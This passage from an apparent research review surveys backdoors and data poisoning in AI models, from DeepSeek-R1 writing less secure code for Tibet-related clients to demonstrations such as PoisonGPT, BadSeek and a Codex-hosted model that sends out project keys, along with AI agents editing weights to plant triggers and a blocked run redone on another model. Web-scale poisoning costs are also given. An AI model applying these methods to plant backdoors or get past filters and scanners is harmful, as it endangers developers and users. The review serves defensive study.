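Search can also cause trouble when no one is attacking. In a July 2025 statement that Willison quotes, xAI reported that Grok 4 searched the internet when people asked for its surname. It found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as the answer. When people asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. xAI dealt with both problems by changing the model's instructions.

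Grok could still be poisoned through its training data, and Musk came close to inviting such an attack. In June 2025, according to PolitiFact, he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train the chatbot on. Some replies claimed that second-hand smoke is harmless and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained on any of these replies. Even if it did, a model that repeats a falsehood to everyone who asks does not have a backdoor.

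Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from differing definitions of data poisoning. Vectra AI defines it as corrupting what a model "learns or retrieves", which covers both hostile web pages and tampered training sets. By that definition, Stelzer poisoned Grok. Anyone investigating whether attackers have changed a model's weights needs the narrower definition, which covers only training.

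### The Pravda network

The debate about Russian propaganda shows the same confusion. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspected they were meant for machines. Enough articles might get the claims into the training data of language models, or into the search results that chatbots consult. INSS (2026), from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists the network among prominent real-world poisoning cases and describes it as a state-level operation. Two other entries on the list, about the image collection LAION and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, come from research, not hostile attacks.

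NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the suspicion in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, raising each story in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to spread it would. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the 450 replies. In 56 replies, they linked directly to an article on one of the network's sites.

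The widely known figure of a third isn't the rate an ordinary user would encounter, because NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had pushed, and two of its three kinds of question lean towards the false answer. The 56 replies with links are better evidence of retrieval than of training, because a chatbot that gives a working link to a particular article has most likely just found it through a search.

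Later in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a smaller audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that mentioned these sites described the claims as unverified or disputed. The team attributed the chatbots' use of the network to data voids, which are gaps in reliable coverage of obscure topics.

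The two teams asked different questions, so the drop from 33% to 5% doesn't mean that the chatbots improved or that either team made a mistake. If the data-void explanation is right, the false claims should become rarer once reliable outlets cover the story, even if the model stays the same. If the claims had entered the model's weights, they should persist with search turned off. Neither team separated the two causes in this way, and both may contribute.

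There is some evidence of intent. NewsGuard pointed to a talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives there, said that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. But Dougan was not speaking as the network's operator, and his talk doesn't show that the campaign worked. The campaign also has no trigger. Its apparent aim is for chatbots to repeat its claims to as many people as possible, whereas a backdoor is meant to stay hidden.

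### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, describes behaviour that is much closer to the definition of a backdoor. Researchers gave R1 ordinary programming tasks and added a few words about who the code was for. In one example, R1 produced secure, ready-to-use code when given only the task. When the researchers added that the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program and handled users' data unsafely. The code also wasn't valid PHP, the language they had asked for.

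Without any such additions, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, and one of the larger effects CrowdStrike reported. If the added words never made a flawed program secure, they introduced flaws into about one in ten programs that would otherwise have been secure (8.2 out of 81). By contrast, the laboratory backdoors in traffic-sign detectors and coding agents worked on most triggered inputs.

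This case does well on the conditions that most of the others fail. Comparing the model's output with and without the added words is the right test for a trigger. CrowdStrike also ran the open-weight model itself, which ruled out a filter or hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers and placed the behaviour in the weights. Programmers who had not agreed to any such behaviour were using R1 for real work.

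CrowdStrike found no evidence that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups, and thought this unlikely. It suggested that the behavior was a side effect of other training. Chinese rules require AI companies to keep their models in line with official positions, and training a model to treat certain subjects as objectionable may also make it do worse work whenever they come up. If so, the behavior is a natural trojan, meaning one that nobody planted deliberately.

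The details of the Tibet example agree with that. A saboteur wants the victim to install the program and notice nothing, and code that isn't valid PHP may fail the first time somebody runs it. The weakness is also too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, who could not count on any particular client receiving a flawed program. A deliberate act is still possible, though the practical result for the programmer in Tibet is the same either way. Settling the question would take DeepSeek's training records or testimony from somebody who worked there.

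### Artists' poisoned images

Some people poison data openly and in self-defence. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists make small changes to their pictures before posting them online, so that an image generator that trains on them without permission might, for example, learn to draw cats from pictures of dogs. According to Vectra AI's summary of the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned samples were enough to control what the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL drew for a given prompt.

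The word in the prompt works rather like a trigger, but if it is an everyday word such as "dog", people would notice the damage almost immediately. People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, so a good number of altered pictures are probably online. Even so, no one has publicly documented an effect on a deployed image generator. Developers may filter the pictures out, or there may be too few for any one subject among the huge number of ordinary ones. A company that did find damage would also have little reason to announce it.

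Vectra AI cites other research which found that enlarging an image with ordinary software weakens the protective changes made by tools that stop a model from copying an artist's style. Nightshade makes related changes, but the research leaves open whether enlarging an image defeats them too.

### How the cases compare

Nobody knows how common these incidents are. Vectra AI looked for a figure in surveys and reports from the World Economic Forum, the SANS Institute, Stanford University and several market-research firms, and found none. Cases become public only when somebody notices odd behaviour and has a reason to publish it, so a backdoor that worked as intended would be the least likely to be reported.

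The last column uses the grades defined earlier for evidence that falls short of a confirmed case. An incident is graded "attempted" only if it involved a hostile actor or, for Nightshade, someone acting against the developer's wishes.

| Case | Depends on a trigger | Stored in the weights | Planted deliberately | In real use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Attempted |
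| Gmail spam filter, 2017–18 | None reported | Effect not measured | Yes | Yes | Attempted |
| VirusTotal samples | No | Not shown | Probably | Yes | Attempted |
| DeepSeek-R1, "Basilisk Venom", 2025 | Claimed, no control test | Not shown | Unclear | Yes | Suspected |
| Grok 4 "god mode" phrase, 2025 | Apparently | Probably not (live search) | Text posted on purpose | Yes | Prompt injection, most likely |
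| Pravda network, 2025 | No | Not shown | Probably | Yes | Suspected |
| DeepSeek-R1, insecure code, 2025 | Yes, but weakly | Yes | No evidence | Yes | Suspected |
| Nightshade, since 2024 | A word in the prompt | Only in experiments | Yes | No affected model known | Attempted |

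## Public demonstrations with backdoored models

Since 2023, several researchers and security companies have published or demonstrated tampered models to persuade people that a downloaded model can be dangerous even when its files contain no malware. Most wanted to prove that tampering is cheap and that a user's normal tests miss it, and they largely succeeded. None measured how many people would adopt a stranger's tampered model or tested whether an attacker could get the trigger to a chosen victim.

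### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded a language model to Hugging Face that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads such a model to build a history tutor. Students get correct answers to most of their questions, so nobody suspects the tutor until someone asks about the moon landing.

The model was an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin changed it with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method for rewriting a single fact. A layer in the model multiplies a table of weights W by a list of numbers k that represents the subject of the sentence. ROME changes W so that the result is Wk + u(v·k) instead of Wk. Adding u moves the model towards the new answer, and the number v·k is large for the chosen subject but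 close to zero for most others, so answers about most other subjects stay the same.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. ToxiGen was an easy test, though, because it concerns hateful language, and a change to one fact about space travel would barely affect the score. Questions about Gagarin, Neil Armstrong and other astronauts would have been a harder test. The general conclusion still seems right, since a fixed list of questions catches an altered fact only if one of them is about that fact.

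The pair uploaded the model from an account called "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" in the real group's name. They acknowledge that this trick depends on a user's mistake, and that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name. The model's page was also less deceptive than an attacker's would be. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it had a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but the notice didn't mention that the model had been tampered with.

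Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted that the model was malicious. They then directed readers to a copy under Mithril Security's name, so Hugging Face may have objected to the impersonation as much as to the edit. A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models need closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, among other measures, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. A safer format would not have helped in this case, because it would still have stored the false fact.

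PoisonGPT had no secret trigger phrase, so it wasn't a backdoor in the strict sense. Anyone who asked an ordinary question about the first man on the moon could get the false answer, so a user could discover it by accident. But the demonstration showed that someone could alter a well-known model's weights without obviously changing its score on a standard benchmark, and then upload the result to a public hub.

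Mithril Security had a commercial reason to publish, because it was building AICert, a tool meant to prove cryptographically which data and code had produced a model. Huynh and Hardouin argue that publishing the training data and code isn't enough to prove this, because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to train the same weights twice. A buyer who repeated the training would get a slightly different model even if the seller had been honest.

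### BadSeek

In early 2025 many people worried that DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe because it came from a Chinese company, and a common reply was that anyone who ran the weights on their own computer had little to fear. Shankar (2025), in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, built a model called BadSeek to challenge that reply. Shankar's concern was danger in the weights, which stay the same wherever the model runs.

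BadSeek was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter coding model. When a user asked for a web page, it added a line that loaded a script from Shankar's website. When used to filter out fraudulent email, it classified all messages from Shankar's domain as safe, even malicious ones.

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and Shankar retrained only the first one. That layer learned to output what the later layers would have received if the operator's instructions had included an order to add the backdoor. The effect resembles that of a poisoned chat template, but a clean template would not prevent it in BadSeek. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

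Shankar published no success rate and no comparison with the original model's accuracy, so BadSeek is evidence that the attack works but doesn't show how reliably. The backdoor was also easier to expose than a serious attacker would want, because BadSeek's reply revealed the hidden instruction when someone asked what its instructions were. Shankar thought further training could easily remove this flaw.

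Other checks looked less promising to Shankar. Comparing the model's weights with the original's shows that they changed but not what the change does, and an attacker could claim it was a small improvement. Human reviewers may catch malicious code, but a developer might run it on their own machine before anyone reviews it. The malicious part could also be as small as a one-letter misspelling in a software package's name.

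In a discussion of *BadSeek* on the forum Hacker News, one reader proposed that developers publish their training data so that others could rebuild the model and compare the two versions. Huynh and Hardouin's point about randomness applies to this proposal too, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model.

### Coding agents and ordinary triggers

The 2026 demonstrations put more emphasis on price. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor into an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear used only ten training examples, according to the security news aggregator ThreatCluster. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* adds that a backdoor of this kind can let an attacker run code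 on the victim's computer or steal data.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents in Anthropic's experiment, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model chooses all the data for that last phase of training. When an outsider plants documents, they are diluted by all the other text a developer collects.

For *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to a trigger, a short French greeting followed by a name. The model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. When the greeting appeared in a request, the model had Codex download and run a script that sent the project's passwords and keys to a server ProjectDiscovery controlled. The weights contained only the script's web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months later without changing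 the model.

The backdoor worked on all 50 triggered prompts, and the model made the correct tool call on all 50 clean ones. The final training run took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the whole project cost less than $50. When a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with very few poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 75% to 98% across three runs that differed only in their random starting points. With somewhat more poisoned examples, the rate rose to at least 99%.

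Fifty clean prompts are too few to show that the backdoor would stay hidden. If the backdoor activates on a fraction p of clean prompts, the chance of seeing no false activations in 50 tries is (1 − p)^50. For p = 5.8%, that chance is about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a false activation rate of one in twenty. A coding agent may handle hundreds of requests a day, so even a rate of one in a hundred would mean several false activations daily.

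The same month, Pillar Security, the company for which Fogel had demonstrated the template attack, announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models. An AI assistant drafted the Datatech Times' news report, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), from the company's announcement and an editor checked it, so the report adds no independent test of the backdoor.

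A trigger greeting that no one would type by accident keeps a backdoor hidden, but someone has to include it in the model's input. Other demonstrations avoided this problem by using the victim's ordinary work as the trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* used a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Five altered open-weight models added unwanted code to every such change and behaved normally on every other task tested. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* used an even more ordinary trigger, an office request to summarise the day's meetings.

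These triggers reach victims without any help from the attacker. The AISLE trigger even targets them by profession, although a change to the kernel must also get past reviewers. Goldberg's trigger is hardly selective, since any office worker may type it, and like timdedid's "What is", it would activate often enough for people to notice.

Another company, CertiK, built a backdoor that needs no trigger in the prompt. Its *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that, given the same prompt, stay harmless on an Nvidia graphics card but run a command on an Apple computer. Computers round their results, and different chips can get slightly different answers, for instance because they add numbers in a different order. With four-digit rounding, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, whereas 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. CertiK trained the model so that such a tiny difference switched on the hidden behaviour.

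A company that tests a model on its servers and then gives it to staff with Apple laptops could miss such a backdoor no matter how many prompts it tries. CertiK advises testing the model on the machines that will run it. The attacker also has little control over who is targeted, because the attack affects everyone with the right hardware.

### TrojanMaxxing

All of these demonstrators needed some skill, whether they trained their models or used an existing editing program. In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues had AI agents do most of the work. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 and edited the weights directly, without training. Earlier that month, Felipe Penha had used Google's Gemini in a similar way to make a small language model give a chosen reply to a question about the weather. Dabholkar and colleagues moved on to vision-language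 models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text.

Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. It could inspect the model, study 50 sample images and write its own analysis programs, but the rules forbade training and automated search. It submitted each promising edit, along with a matching image trigger, to a scoring program that tested them on 50 other images the agent couldn't see. The trigger could change each pixel by at most four steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

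Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the agents had to make them pass any image containing the trigger. The other two answer questions about text in an image, and the agents had to make them reply "1337" whatever the document said. Where two costs appear below, the first is for Opus and the second is for Mythos.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Cost of AI use | Weights changed | Attack success rate |
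|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.89 billion | Screening images | $22.52 | 23,757 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard | 3.75 billion | Screening images | $15.07 and $18.95 | 712,463 and 859,668 | 98–100% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.30 billion | Screening images | $9.80 and $29.12 | 632,831 and 13,829 | 98–100% |
| PaliGemma | 3 billion | Reading text | $10 | 404,113 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 billion | Reading text | $21 | 57,447 | 78–100% |

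Adding the backdoors changed the models' scores on clean images by at most 0.02. But the original screening models scored only about 0.5 on one of the three benchmarks, so they might have missed a good deal of unsafe material even without a backdoor.

Most failures involved tall, narrow images. On a set of scanned receipts, Qwen2-VL gave the attacker's exact reply, "1337", for 78% of triggered images, but for only 55% of those between two and three times as tall as they were wide. When it failed to give that exact reply, it gave a garbled version of it, never the right answer. A shop that relied on the model would lose the real figure either way, though garbled text is more likely to make an employee check the receipt.

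Dabholkar and colleagues built the sandbox and the scoring program, supplied tools, and wrote a step-by-step method for the agent to follow, so they understate their own contribution when they write that an attacker can create a backdoor simply by asking an agent to do it. Their cost figures cover only the use of the AI, not the researchers' time or the server with its expensive graphics card. ProjectDiscovery's final training run cost about $8, less than any of the agents' successful runs, although the tasks differ. The agents' main advantage is that they could replace expertise, which many would-be attackers lack.

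Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight reported runs, the one in which Mythos was working on LlavaGuard. The instructions presented the job as harmless weight editing, which may be why the filters didn't stop the other seven. Opus completed the same job on LlavaGuard, so a blocked attacker could have switched models.

Compression may be a bigger obstacle. Dabholkar and colleagues tested six of their seven backdoored models at two levels of compression. The backdoor that Opus put in ShieldGemma 2 survived both. PaliGemma's backdoor still worked 96% of the time after the stronger compression, but the model then agreed with an equally compressed original on only 74% of clean inputs. The team concludes that compression either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model, but the stronger compression disabled Opus's backdoor in QwenGuard while the model still matched the original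 on 98% of clean inputs. An attacker can test whether a backdoor survives compression before publishing the model.

The team also gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, without the original model or any sample images, and asked whether someone had edited them. The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The edits formed small, separate circuits that stood out from the smooth patterns around them. But the agent only had to recognise an edited model, while a useful scanner would have to distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning.

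### Whether people would download the models

The demonstrations give good reason to think that hubs don't test how models behave before publishing them. PoisonGPT stayed up until its makers admitted what they had done, and Shankar put BadSeek's weights on Hugging Face under an obvious name. Featherless AI, a commercial hosting service, also lists BadSeek, and its page, *badseek v2*, describes the model as backdoored. BadSeek is a poor test of whether a hub would catch a concealed backdoor, because it is openly labeled and a hub may knowingly allow research models.

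In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor hidden in one of seven very small models on Hugging Face. Every open-source backdoor scanner the organisers tried passed all seven as clean, and several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers picked both the models and the scanners, so the result provides little evidence about larger models or tools that aren't public.

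It is harder to judge whether strangers would use a tampered model, because demonstrators usually announce the tampering. Demand for altered models suggests that some would. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face in November 2026 with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals had uploaded most of them, and some had millions of downloads.

But those download figures are for the most successful uploads, and a model from a new account is unlikely to match them. The five malicious models that Düzgün found had a few thousand downloads between them, which is probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect. A backdoored model without malware in its files might stay up much longer and build a reputation, but no demonstration has tested this.

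An attacker's chance of harming a particular victim is roughly the product of four probabilities: that the victim installs the model, that the trigger reaches the model, that the backdoor then works, and that nothing blocks the result. The published success rates measure only the third. Suppose, for illustration, that one potential victim in 1,000 installs the model, the trigger reaches the model in one in ten of those cases, and the backdoor always works and is never blocked. The attacker then succeeds against one potential victim in 10,000. Cutting the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 80% would change that result much less than a tenfold error in the assumed installation rate would.

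How the trigger would reach the model depends on the attack. In ProjectDiscovery's training examples, the greeting comes at the end of the user's message, which an outsider normally doesn't write. With a tampered image screener, the attacker can upload a picture containing the trigger, but many sites recompress uploads, which might damage such a faint pattern. The attacker also has to know or guess which site runs the screener.

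## Experiments on poisoning training data from outside

An attacker with no access to a model can still write text that its developer trains on. For that text to create a backdoor, the attacker has to get it onto web pages, a crawler (a program that copies pages in bulk) has to collect it, and it has to pass the developer's filters. The model then has to learn the hidden behaviour and retain it through later training. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and on fairly small models, and they simulated the poisoning instead of putting harmful text on real websites.

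### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an attacker to do so.

One attack exploits how people share large image datasets. The publisher of a dataset such as LAION-400M releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. The same amount would buy control of a similar share of COYO-700M, another large dataset.

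To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team answered requests only with error messages, and tested the effect of poisoning on its own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%). A model trained on that copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. The attack worked only on that picture, so it wasn't a backdoor with a trigger that the attacker could add to others.

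The other method is to vandalize Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy preserves whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. The program went through articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. From past edits, they estimated that well-timed vandalism could get into 6.5% of English articles. They edited nothing themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

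To check whether somebody had already tried the domain trick, the team also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain speculator showing an advertisement. After the team's warning, six of the datasets added digital fingerprints of their images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. But harmless changes also alter the fingerprint, so good images get rejected too. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

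### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on language models had typically poisoned a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), an attacker would need to poison 260 million tokens, and larger models would require even more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a share of the data or only a certain number of documents.

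The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, drawn only from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

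Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

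With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, about 600 times less than a 0.1% share would have required. The 13-billion-parameter model was also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. It probably also helps that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

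The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An outsider seldom has access to fine-tuning data, though a hired contractor might.

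Some people take the result to show more than Souly and colleagues claim, namely that 250 web pages could backdoor a leading chatbot. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, and they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Matsuoka adds that the result doesn't by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to steal data.

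### Comments on ordinary web pages

The steps that Souly and colleagues skipped are the subject of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers an attacker who posts automated comments under articles and blog posts, much as propagandists do, but who is writing for crawlers instead of people. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use, so the chance that a given page carries the poison into the training data is a product of three factors:

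P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page accepts comments. Graf and colleagues found comment systems on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

P(captured) is the chance that a comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text. The team took saved copies of pages, replaced the real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard extraction program, which kept 71.9% of the pairs.

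P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The team used the filters from Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so most rejections probably had little to do with the poison. This may also be why the comments did not have a significantly better chance of passing after an AI model reworded them over several rounds with feedback from the filters.

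Multiplying the factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.00134).

An attacker would post comments on only 3.4% of those 190,000 pages, or about 6,300, because most of them have no comment section and can be skipped. That is a small number for a spammer. But many comment sections require an account. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let anyone post without an account.

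The formula also doesn't account for comments that moderators or spam filters delete, because the team posted only to test sites on its own machines. It starts from pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so it assumes that the crawler comes back after the comment appears. The table shows how much the estimate changes under other assumptions. The deletion rate in the third row is invented for illustration, and the last row uses a result on rewriting explained below.

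| Assumptions | Chance for a random page | Random pages to check | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three factors as measured | 0.13% | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| Only pages that need no account | 0.030% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| No account, and moderators delete nine comments in ten | 0.0030% | 8.2 million | 63,000 |
| The three factors, then rewriting of gibberish by an AI model | 0.0016% | 15 million | 530,000 |

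Every row uses the figure of 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues, but their attack differs from planting comments. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, whereas a planted comment is a few dozen words on somebody else's page. An attacker relying on comments might need many more than 250.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the archive that allows comments.

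### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before they train on it. To test how this affects poisoned data, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish attacks survived in only 1.2% of the pages. For an attack meant to unlock harmful answers, 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers, which the backdoor needs to work. Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages.

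Rewriting therefore seems to defend well against nonsense triggers but poorly against lies in ordinary prose. The team did not test triggers that are themselves ordinary phrases, and rewriting wouldn't necessarily stop those. A developer who trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones would also still be training on the poisoned text.

Advertisements proved impractical for poisoning training data, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to show text on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them.

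The team then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but 76% of the slots held frames that browsers seal off from the rest of the page, so the crawler's copy did not include their text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all either automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. The study covered automatically placed advertisements, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner normally approves.

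### What remains after instruction tuning

Poisoned training data matters only if it changes the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival brands, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples (instruction tuning) and measured again.

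Before instruction tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every model size. Instruction tuning removed much of the shift in the smallest model and nearly all of it in the two largest.

| Parameters | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
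| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models thus retained less than 15% of the effect, but only at the highest dose. The initial shift was smaller at lower doses, and the largest model kept 18% of it at a tenth of the highest dose and 21% at a hundredth. The team used only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

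Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, required a lot of text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the dose came to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length the team tested. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus. The resulting preference would be 2.3 points stronger than in a clean model, a difference few users would ever notice.

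A preference for Boeing also has no trigger, so these experiments do not show what ordinary chat training does to a backdoor. Such training may remove a general opinion more easily than a response to a trigger phrase, because the opinion can come up in many conversations while the training examples never contain the phrase.

### Planting a command instead of an opinion

The newest experiment, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, did use a trigger, and the effect grew with model size. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

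In its most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. An employee's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker does not have to deliver it. With 32 tries per prompt, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The largest model's average success per try was 50.9%, so its high score was not due only to repeated attempts. Results varied a good deal between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model.

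The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and gave the malicious command. Others only stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note describing a routine software fix. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the imitated conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that models absorb the prose as a fact about the world, which later training does not correct. Such documents are also harder to filter out, because they contain no gibberish or suspicious dialogue.

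An attacker who wants to choose the victim would succeed less often. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time on the largest model.

The attack also took far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of individual tries. With 250 documents, the rate was zero in every run at all three sizes. Each low-dose test was run only once, and the 4-billion-parameter model had only one test at 250 documents, but the results are direct evidence that 250 documents are not always enough. If half a million documents had to arrive as comments, an attacker would need to post nearly 13 million, given the survival rates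 that Graf and colleagues measured.

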